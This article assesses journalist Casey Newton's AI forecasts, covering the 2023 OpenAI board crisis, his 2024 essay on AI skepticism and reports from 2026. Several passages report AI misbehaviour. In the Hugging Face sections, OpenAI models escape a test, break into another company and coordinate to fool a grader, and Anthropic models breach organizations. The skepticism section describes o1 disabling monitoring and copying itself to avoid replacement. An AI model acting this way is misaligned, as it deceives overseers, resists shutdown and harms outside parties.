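# Casey Newton's predictions about AI in Platformer and on Hard Fork, and how they turned out

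## Who is Casey Newton, and what has he said he expects from AI?

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco who founded and edits Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies and their effects on democracy. From the fall of 2022 to September 2026, he also hosted Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times podcast, with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper. Newton thinks AI is powerful and dangerous and that many of its critics underrate it. He has publicly taken the technology seriously since soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and has published lists of predictions in that time, so much of what he said can now be checked against what happened.

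### From social networks to AI

From 2013 to 2020, Newton worked full time at Vox Media, the publisher of the technology site The Verge, according to Platformer's *Ethics policy*. He was The Verge's Silicon Valley editor for years, covering content moderation and the labor practices of large technology companies. Newton writes in *Casey Newton*, the biography on his website, that he was a National Magazine Award finalist for his reporting on the people harmed by the work of building the internet. He started Platformer in October 2020 and puts its weekly readership above 200,000.

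In his farewell column, *What was Hard Fork?* (2026), Newton recalls that he and Roose pitched the podcast in 2021, at the height of enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, and assumed they would cover the effort to rebuild the internet on the blockchain, the shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies. Crypto was already in decline when the show launched, and one of the first episodes dealt with the collapse of the exchange FTX. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks into the run. The hosts began inviting executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked them from the start how they meant to build their systems safely. Four months in, Roose published a long and unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Newton credits with bringing AI safety into mainstream discussion. The conversation also drew ridicule, which he took as an early sign that commentators would go to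 great lengths to deny that anything important was happening.

Newton writes that for most of Hard Fork's run, the hosts used the show mainly to try to understand AI, and that more people listened as they talked about it more. The growing audience is a sign of public interest, but it also gave the hosts a commercial reason to keep talking about AI.

Newton and Roose ended Hard Fork in September 2026 and moved to their own company. Its podcast, Machine Gods, began in October in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR. The show comes out twice a week, and NPR (2026) plans to bring it to its member radio stations in early 2027.

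### What he expects

Newton uses four terms throughout his coverage. A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on LLMs. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

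There is no agreed test for AGI, which complicates checking forecasts about it. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026) took the episode as proof that AGI had become a marketing term, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Newton set out his full position on AI in December 2024 in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a Platformer essay against critics who dismiss the technology. He wrote that AI was going to transform human life, "potentially quite radically", and that the change could bring great benefits and great harm. He thought readers had many reasons to distrust technology companies, the main one being that the companies might succeed in what they were trying to build. He called AI "real", meaning that it was a genuine innovation that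 would probably sustain a large and profitable industry.

Newton was much more careful about superintelligence. He wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the LLMs then in development would reach it, and he described that week's new OpenAI model, a version of o1, only as another possible step in that direction. He expected a great deal from AI but did not commit himself to its makers' strongest predictions. Critics who say he predicted imminent superintelligence are wrong, at least about this essay.

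Some of this restraint came from his readers. In 2023 Newton asked them how he should cover AI, and they told him to avoid predictions and report day-to-day developments. He has not followed this advice strictly, since he publishes predictions every year and Hard Fork had a year-end predictions episode.

Newton does not appear to have given a date for AGI or a probability that it will arrive by a particular year. Neither figure is in the 2024 essay or in the manifesto for the new podcast, where it would have been natural to include one. In that manifesto, *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism" and place it between the views of skeptics and accelerationists. The skeptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, think LLMs have flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence. The accelerationists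 want the government to push the technology forward as fast as possible. The hosts offer listeners "considered uncertainty". They write that nothing is inevitable, and they expect neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia that some boosters promise will follow AGI.

That attitude is defensible on an uncertain subject, but it is very hard to test, because a writer who holds that a million outcomes remain possible has not committed to any one of them. Since 2024, Newton has changed his view of whom to believe. In the manifesto, he credits the people who warn of catastrophic risk with having "been right about a lot of things for a long time". A month earlier, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) acknowledged that AI companies are flawed messengers who can reasonably be accused of marketing, blame-shifting and trying to capture their regulators, but he still urged readers to take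 their warnings seriously.

### How he responded to a short timeline

In April 2025 Newton and Roose interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who does give dates for his predictions. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, accusing it of a reckless culture, and now led the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He and several co-authors had just released *AI 2027*, a fictional but closely researched account of the next few years. In the story, a company builds AI that programs better than the best human engineers and uses it to speed up its AI research. About six months later the systems can do all of the AI research themselves, and progress in algorithms runs some 25 times faster. By the end of 2027 they are vastly superior to humans. Readers then choose between an ending in which the developers slow down and bring the systems under control and one in which they race on and lose control of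 them.

Kokotajlo expressed less confidence than the story suggests. On the show, he put the chance of fully autonomous, superhuman coding agents by the end of 2027 at 50 percent, and said the later stages could go five times slower or faster than in the story. His co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later by the time of publication, though nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

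The transcript of the episode, The New York Times' *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), has no speaker labels, so telling the hosts apart takes some care. Roose had written about the scenario the week before, and the outside experts' doubts came from his reporting. One prominent researcher had told him it looked like an April Fool's joke. Roose also read an email from David Autor, an MIT economist, who thought that LLMs amplify one important part of human cognition and that amplifying it further would not supply the missing parts. Kokotajlo agreed and replied that his scenario includes several more changes of method between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

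Judging by the order of turns, Newton was probably the host who vouched for Kokotajlo's record. The host told listeners that Kokotajlo "just got a lot of things right" in "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 essay that Kokotajlo has since graded himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The same host then guessed that anyone who put the conversation in a time capsule and opened it in 2027 would find that "a good number of things in that scenario actually did come true".

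If those words are Newton's, they are about as close as he has come to endorsing a timeline, but they are vague. He named no particular events and did not say how many would count as "a good number." The prediction can't be settled until 2027, though recent news has favored it. Newton and Roose point to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and to industry warnings that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is approaching. Both closely resemble parts of the plot of *AI 2027*.

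Later remarks in the episode are certainly Newton's. He had spent the week reporting on Llama 4, a new model from Meta. The company had entered a specially tuned version in LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare unlabeled chatbot answers, while releasing a different version for download. Newton said his trust in Meta as an AI company had fallen dramatically. He conceded that some listeners would think he was overreacting, but argued that it mattered because Kokotajlo had just described how powerful these systems were about to become, and a company that would cheat on a benchmark might do worse with such power.

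Newton took the possibility that Kokotajlo's dates were roughly right as a reason to hold companies to a stricter standard now, without endorsing or disputing the dates themselves. The stricter standard would be sensible even if the scenario ran years late. The hosts also presented an alternative to short timelines at a 2026 live show, The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3*, where they paired Kokotajlo with Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who expects AI to spread through society like a "normal" technology.

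### Conflicts of interest and the charge of promotion

Newton has a conflict of interest, which he discloses. In January 2025 his partner, now his fiancé, started work as a software engineer at Anthropic. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. According to Platformer's policy, the fiancé found the job independently of Newton, does not pass on confidential information and is not a source. Newton links to the disclosure in every edition, and at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. The December 2024 essay came out shortly before the job began, and the *AI 2027* interview and the 2026 columns came out afterward. Newton also says he owns no individual stocks and that Platformer takes no payment or advertising from companies it covers.

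Machine Gods has outside funders, including Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as Newsroom America reported in *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The hosts say the funders will not influence editorial decisions.

Newton's critics mostly make a different complaint, that he promotes the industry. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, answered the 2024 essay a few months later with an article whose title reversed the essay's. According to daily.dev's summary, Zitron argues that generative AI has failed to deliver meaningful advances, and that Newton and Roose feed its hype cycles while neglecting its economic and ethical problems. Zitron also accuses Newton of having blindly hyped the metaverse, the network of virtual worlds on which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, staked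 the company's future in 2021. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* uses Newton's essay as an example of a wider fault in technology journalism, a readiness to dismiss people who challenge the industry's account of itself.

The part about the metaverse is half right. Newton published a column called *What the metaverse pessimists are missing*, whose subheading described Meta's grand vision as "already well on its way". That was wrong. Dave Karpf, who had expected the metaverse to fail since 2021, writes in *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?* that Meta spent more than $80 billion on the effort with little to show for it. But Newton also published *Why people are mad at the metaverse*, whose subheading called the idea "too hyped, too hard, and too much" before asking what would follow if it happened anyway, so he was aware of the case against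 it. He still overrated the metaverse, which is a fair reason to read his enthusiasm for the next big technology with some caution, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. Even Karpf calls the analogy between the two "interesting-but-inexact".

Newton does not seem to have replied directly to the metaverse charge, but he has replied to Zitron. A Wired profile of Zitron included a remark by Newton that Longreads (2025) ranked among the most vitriolic it had ever read in a profile. Longreads also pointed out that Zitron works as a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI. Newton defends his position by saying that he fears the technology because he believes in its power. In the manifesto, he adds that reporters are constantly tempted to ask only what is bad about a new technology, and that it is "hollow and timid" never to ask what could go right. He also admits to some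 weakness for a good story, writing in the farewell column that if Hard Fork had started a little earlier, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried might have come on the show and "beguiled us".

Newton's defense answers the charge that he cheers for AI companies better than the charge that he is useful to them. An AI company that is raising money can profit from a columnist's alarm as well as his praise, since both give investors reason to think its product is powerful. Newton knows this, and has included marketing among the motives people can reasonably suspect behind the companies' own warnings.

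### How to score him

No single event can settle whether Newton is too close to the industry, and the same is true of much of what he writes. "Take these warnings seriously" is a framing claim, a judgment about what matters or whom to believe. Later events can support or weaken such a claim without settling it. A checkable forecast is a statement about the future that a later event can show to be right or wrong. Framing claims deserve an account of the evidence for and against them, but they shouldn't be graded as right or wrong.

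Forecasts do get one:

- **Right:** the event happened, as he worded it and by the date he gave.
- **Partly right:** the main thing happened, but late, on a smaller scale, or with some of the details wrong.
- **Wrong:** the date passed without it, or the opposite happened.
- **Undecided:** the date is still to come, or the public evidence does not settle the matter.

Statements introduced by "I suspect" or "my guess is" count as forecasts, but claims that something "could" or "may" happen do not, because nothing can refute them. Newton's predictions include those in texts he signed with Roose, but not those made by guests on their podcast. Any statement that AGI has or has not arrived counts as a framing claim unless it comes with a test.

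The marks also don't measure how hard a forecast was to get right. Lifland said on AXRP that vague statements are more likely to turn out true, but that specific ones are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. Newton should therefore get more credit for a correct guess about something most of his readers doubted than for a correct guess that AI companies will spend more next year.

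## Did he read the safety disputes at OpenAI correctly, from the 2023 board crisis to 2026?

Newton mostly read the disputes correctly. He saw within days that OpenAI's board had mishandled the firing of chief executive Sam Altman, but that its concerns still deserved a hearing. He was badly wrong about the company's ability to raise money. His early defense of the board also put more weight on AI risk and Altman's side businesses than the later evidence supports, since that evidence is mostly about Altman's honesty.

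### The firing and the return

Newton told the history of OpenAI's structure in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published on 20 November 2023, three days after the firing. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. Four years later, the cost of training large models forced OpenAI to take private investors' money, so it set up a business underneath the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control and could fire the chief executive or halt the company's work on AGI. Its job was to put safe development ahead of profit.

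The board had six members: Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit in solidarity, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered both men a new research division. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the two came back. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, apologized and backed his return. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo was the only old director who kept a seat.

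### Did the board overplay its hand?

Newton wrote his first column on the crisis while Altman was still out. He argued that the board had overplayed its hand, that it could never have won a fight with so popular a leader, and that it had "failed entirely" as a steward of OpenAI as an institution. The evidence for this framing is strong. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the directors had rushed the decision without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected it to destabilize the company.

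Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive, testified in 2026 that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the board fired Altman, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She accused Altman of sometimes deceiving her and others, but she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

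A week after his first column, Newton gave the board some credit. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, he reported that Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the board kept D'Angelo on it, gave the departing directors some say over their successors and won a promise of an independent investigation. Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats. "It's not nothing," Newton wrote, but the gains soon counted for little. Altman rejoined the board as soon as the investigation ended, and Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic firing.

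Newton overstated the damage when he wrote that the board had "effectively ended OpenAI as we know it", since the company survived and kept Sam Altman as its leader. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, argues that the lasting change was in who holds power, because the board's right to dismiss Altman now means very little in practice. He also warns against treating the crisis mainly as a story about incompetent directors, since those directors are gone and Altman still runs the company.

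Newton's forecasts were **right**, though easy. On 20 November 2023 he called further twists "all but certain", and Altman returned the next day. On 27 November he expected the departing directors to speak eventually, to investigators or the public. Toner gave a long interview in May 2024, and she and McCauley both testified in 2026.

### Was the firing about safety?

Newton admitted in his first column that he did not know why the board had acted. Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took as a sign that the company was moving too fast. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, and another executive had denied that safety was the reason.

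Newton then made the best case he could for the board. He pointed out that Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and that funded early research into AI's long-term risks. He thought the movement had been right to expect rapid progress and that a nonprofit board ought to plan for the worst. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought The Atlantic's reporting that weekend strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of a conflict between fast commercialization and cautious research.

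The later evidence is mainly about trust. WilmerHale concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That finding has limits because a committee of the new board was WilmerHale's client, and OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). But the old directors' accounts largely agree with it. Toner said in the 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

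Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added much more detail in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. In her account, Sutskever collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies and other misconduct, many of them backed by screenshots from Murati. The most serious was an attempt to push out Toner, who had published an article that Altman disliked. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had never said so.

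A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 drew on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compiled while at OpenAI. The magazine described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A month later, witnesses repeated many of the accusations under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" for the firing and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written to the board in 2023 of a "consistent pattern of lying".

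Altman denies it, and told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the verdict did not settle the question. WilmerHale had concluded that the board had the discretion to fire Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

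Mowshowitz concludes that the board fired Altman for ordinary offenses that should get any chief executive fired, not over safety. He thinks Altman's allies spread the safety story to discredit people who worry about AI. He is probably right about the immediate cause, since no good evidence has emerged that the directors were reacting to a particular dangerous model or trying to slow the company down.

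But several of the alleged deceptions concerned safety reviews. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner said that such inaccurate information had made it basically impossible for the board to know how well the company's safety processes worked. The dispute was about trust, and safety was one of the main things the board had to trust Altman on. The board's main power was to halt dangerous work, and it could not use that power sensibly if it could not believe what he told it.

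That supports Newton's claim that the directors "were right to worry about the terms on which we build the future". This is another framing claim, and later testimony also supports it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that a former employee named Campbell told the court the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Mowshowitz adds that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers, who work on keeping AI in line with human intentions, left after the crisis. He also credits the company with handling its releases more responsibly than many of its rivals.

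Newton's claim about Altman's outside ventures also holds up. He listed a new venture fund, a planned AI chip company and Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. The chip plan worried him most, because it might speed up AI development while Altman was supposed to be running a cautious nonprofit. He also asked what Altman had told the board about these projects. The best evidence for Newton's claim emerged later. Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund and had not told the directors. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary and for tax purposes. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, which suggests the new board also saw a weakness there.

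He was less convincing when he suggested that Altman could have managed the board's concerns by sticking to one job. Most of the complaints that came out later were about how Altman treated OpenAI's directors and executives, and giving up Worldcoin would not have resolved them.

Newton also reported on 27 November that the board had never received a letter about Q*, an OpenAI model that could solve basic math problems. Reuters had written that staff researchers sent the directors a letter warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. Newton's statement was reporting from unnamed sources, so it isn't scored as a forecast, but it has held up well. It fits WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not prompt the firing. Someone may still have written such a letter and never delivered it.

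Newton updated his account when Hagey's reporting appeared. In Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, he accepted that she had settled what the board meant when it said Altman was not "consistently candid". He still thought the directors had overreached, but in a passage reproduced in asator's *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, he asked what would have changed if they had told the public everything at once. According to Hagey, they stayed silent to protect Murati, the source of much of their evidence. Murati knew that evidence better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman to stay, so publishing it might not have won over the staff either.

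### Could OpenAI still raise money?

Newton made his worst forecast when Altman was gone and most of the staff were threatening to follow. He found it "extremely difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could raise the money it needed for its ambitions. He was **wrong**. Investors had valued the company at up to $90 billion before the crisis, and in March 2026 they committed $122 billion in a single round at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), OpenAI received another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about fourteen times the 2023 figure.

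In Newton's defense, he was describing an OpenAI that had lost Altman, its chief fundraiser, and the board reversed that within two days. Nobody knows how much the company could have raised without him. But in the same column Newton called more twists all but certain, so he should have allowed for the most obvious one, Altman's return.

Newton was right about how much money OpenAI would need. A former employee had described the company to him as "a money incinerator", and the description still fits. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and could burn through $45 billion in cash over the year, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). By early December it was having trouble finishing its latest funding round, even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. It had also moved its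 stock market debut to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) points out that OpenAI had usually raised more than its target until then. If OpenAI does run short of money, it will be three years later than Newton expected and for different reasons.

OpenAI's search for money also changed the structure that had allowed the board to fire Altman. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit still controls it, but Olson writes that the new directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. Before the change, Mowshowitz warned that the nonprofit might receive far too little for what it gave up. Altman told the court that the result was an "extremely large charity". Newton feared in 2023 that the crisis would leave the development of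 superintelligence driven by profit, and OpenAI has moved some way in that direction.

### The Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI models worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while undergoing an internal cybersecurity test. Newton wrote about the attack several times, including in a July column on "AI denialism" and in Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*.

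Newton then had to correct his claim that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. After he made that claim, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate for six days. Newton explained in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) that the models already had a way to get the answers. They wrongly believed an automated grader would check how they had reached the answers, and most of those that attacked were looking for information that would help them fool it.

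Newton called this an error he had been making since the first reports, and he put the correction in the body of the column, where readers would see it. The correction was easy to make, because the true motive made the attack more alarming and so strengthened his general view of AI. It also changed what the incident was evidence of, since models that work together to mislead their overseers are closer to what AI safety researchers have warned about for years than models that steal answers to cheat on a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to" a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgment with no agreed scale, and Newton quoted it without adopting the number.

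The column's subheading was about whether "we" should listen to an industry "begging for a slowdown". Newton observed that US law had not required OpenAI to disclose so much, and asked whether lawmakers should respond to the findings by working faster on ways to pace AI development. The investigation also strengthened the case he made on 7 September for heeding the companies' warnings, since people outside OpenAI had now examined the evidence, although OpenAI had chosen to give them access. The investigators could not rule out that the OpenAI model they used to analyze the records had misled them.

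Three days later Newton turned to public opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed 159 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Newton admitted that the post made little impression on him at first because he was so used to hearing such warnings. In 2023 he had written that the board crisis made AI safety advocates look like "laughingstocks". Now Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

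Newton concluded that public sentiment was changing quickly and "only really moving in one direction". View counts on social media are poor evidence for that, since people also share posts they find ridiculous. But others had noticed the trend before Coxon's post. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in May that public perception of AI was quite negative and seemed to be getting worse. Newton was more cautious about legislation, writing that it was unclear whether Sanders' bill had much chance. Congress had not passed it by early December.

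By October, some people wanted to go further and consider limits on how smart a language model can be. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported from The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, on this push. He attributed the new urgency partly to the Hugging Face attack.

Other writers were more suspicious of the companies. In September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should "pace the frontier", meaning slow the release of more capable models. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also thought that outside monitoring would achieve little without government penalties. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the calls for a slowdown might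 be sincere but argued that a pause would also suit the leading labs' business strategy.

Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers have reason to scrutinize any column that supports a position held by the company's chief executive. But Newton was already defending caution in November 2023, before he had that conflict of interest. He also prominently featured Coxon's attack on Anthropic and reported that the company's models, too, had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations.

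### The path of least resistance

Newton ended his first column on the board crisis by writing "I suspect it will now be a long time" before anyone else in the industry tried anything but "the path of least resistance". He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

The calls for a slowdown came almost three years later and have led to little action so far. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the companies had made no formal agreement to slow down, though the White House was planning to vet new models and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a week after METR published its report on the attack, and followed it with a cybersecurity model in November. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

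Still, OpenAI opened an embarrassing failure to outside investigators when no law required it to, and Anthropic hired METR to examine its own incidents. The forecast is **partly right**. The companies have kept racing, but some have begun to accept outside scrutiny they could have avoided.

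## Was his 2024 essay against AI skepticism right?

Newton was right about the technology but described its skeptics poorly. ChatGPT's weekly audience has quadrupled since he wrote the essay, and AI has solved mathematical problems that most researchers expected to remain unsolved for decades. But Gary Marcus, his main example of a skeptic, agreed with him on more than readers would have guessed. It is still unclear whether the industry will ever pay back its investors.

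### The argument

Platformer published the essay on 5 December 2024. It opens at the first Curve conference in Berkeley, where Newton had spent a weekend with engineers, safety researchers, academics and former officials. He admitted the event was one-sided, since he couldn't recall anyone saying that AI should speed up. He was struck most by a gap between critics who work on AI and critics who write about it from outside. He associated the insiders with the view that AI is "real and dangerous", which he shares, and the outsiders with the view that it is "fake and sucks".

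By "AI" he meant generative AI and the LLMs behind it. To show it was real, he pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to the quarter-trillion dollars technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. He put more weight on ten uses from 2024. For example, an Australian bank said AI had halved its customers' scam losses, and researchers had used AI to piece together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. Hundreds of thousands of people had also formed intimate relationships with chatbots.

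The spending is the weakest of this evidence. Newton argued that the industry is usually right in aggregate, but a budget only shows what executives believe, and they can be wrong, as Meta's were about the metaverse.

He then gave the skeptics an argument in four steps:

1. LLMs predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent.
2. Making them larger, with more data and computing power, has begun to bring diminishing returns.
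3. These limits come from the approach itself, and companies may never get around them.
4. Silicon Valley will therefore probably never recoup its investment, because the products will never be good enough for most people to pay for them.

Newton thought the skeptics had also concluded, though they rarely said so, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that LLMs will fade as NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom, did. He associated this view with Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.

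Newton replied that these critics focus on AI's weakest abilities while the people building it keep improving its best ones. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's reasoning, and by 2023 GPT-4 could answer the same prompts correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander had described this cycle in 2022, in which a critic finds a task that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds a harder one.

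To support the claim that AI is "dangerous", Newton cited OpenAI's own tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. When testers indicated to o1 that they were monitoring it and would shut it down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself over the new model in 2 percent of cases. Newton called this "probably no reason to panic", because OpenAI had given the model free rein to misbehave.

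That was thin evidence in 2024. It looks stronger after the Hugging Face attack, which happened outside any controlled test. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on the incident. In that test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

### Did he describe the skeptics fairly?

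Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that Newton emailed him in the afternoon, received a set of notes and published two hours later. In those notes, Marcus had said that AGI will come but needs new ideas. He wants LLMs to be one tool among many in hybrid systems, and has never said they will disappear.

His complaint is fair. Newton knew Marcus's real position, since he reported later in the essay that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive by some other route. Newton also conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but justified using him as an example because Marcus's arguments help people who do say it. That is a bad reason to present Marcus as the main representative of a view he rejects. Still, Marcus had predicted that AI would "soon flame out", which is fairly close to what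 happened to NFTs.

Marcus and Newton also agreed about a good deal. Both wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and Marcus thought society should start preparing immediately even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns. He objected most to the choice between "fake" and "dangerous", since a system can be dangerous because it is unreliable, for instance when an army uses it to pick targets.

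Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, makes the best version of this objection in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He distinguishes two ways a new technology can fail. It can work as intended but have unexpected effects at a larger scale, which is roughly Newton's worry. Or institutions can come to depend on it before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example is ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Police departments, encouraged by credulous journalists, spent millions on it, but its error rate never fell far enough for them to rely on it.

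Karpf accepts that generative AI is real and works better than ShotSpotter, but thinks the industry manufactures the hype around it. When Altman says AI will "solve all of physics", the promise helps him raise money whether or not it comes true. *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (Ongweso, 2024) is harsher, arguing that Newton relied on press releases and product launches and ignored the industry's finances and the harm it was already doing. Disconnect adds that many of the stories in Newton's list don't support what he said about them, and points out that in January 2024 Newton said he deeply regretted having tried to keep an open mind about crypto.

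Newton had no good answer to Karpf's second kind of failure. User numbers cannot show whether a hospital should trust a chatbot, and he did not address that question. The charge of manufactured hype has held up less well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Readers who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The leaders were closer to the truth about the speed of progress than most of the people who discounted them, even though executives have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

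The education writer Benjamin Riley objected to how Newton sorted the skeptics. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) counts at least nine kinds, among them cognitive scientists, linguists, artists, teachers and a "Princeton school" that likes AI but doubts it will kill everyone. He thinks only one group comes close to "fake and sucks", the "neo-Luddites", where he puts Zitron and the site Pivot to AI. When Riley pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI. Willison (2024), a programmer, agreed with Riley's description of him as a technical skeptic.

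So the camp exists, but it is small. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, whom Riley puts in the Princeton school, has also written about skeptics who consider AI practically useless. Newton's mistake was to treat them as representative of everyone outside the industry who has doubts. The writer Max Read probably gave the most accurate account of what went wrong when he suggested in early 2025 that Newton and columnists like him were answering a dismissive mood on social media and had little to say to the many rigorous critics.

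Some critics misread Newton too. Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024) says he insists that superintelligence is "coming soon", and Riley writes that Newton's camp thinks AI may soon lead to AGI, but neither claim is in Newton's essay.

### The second round

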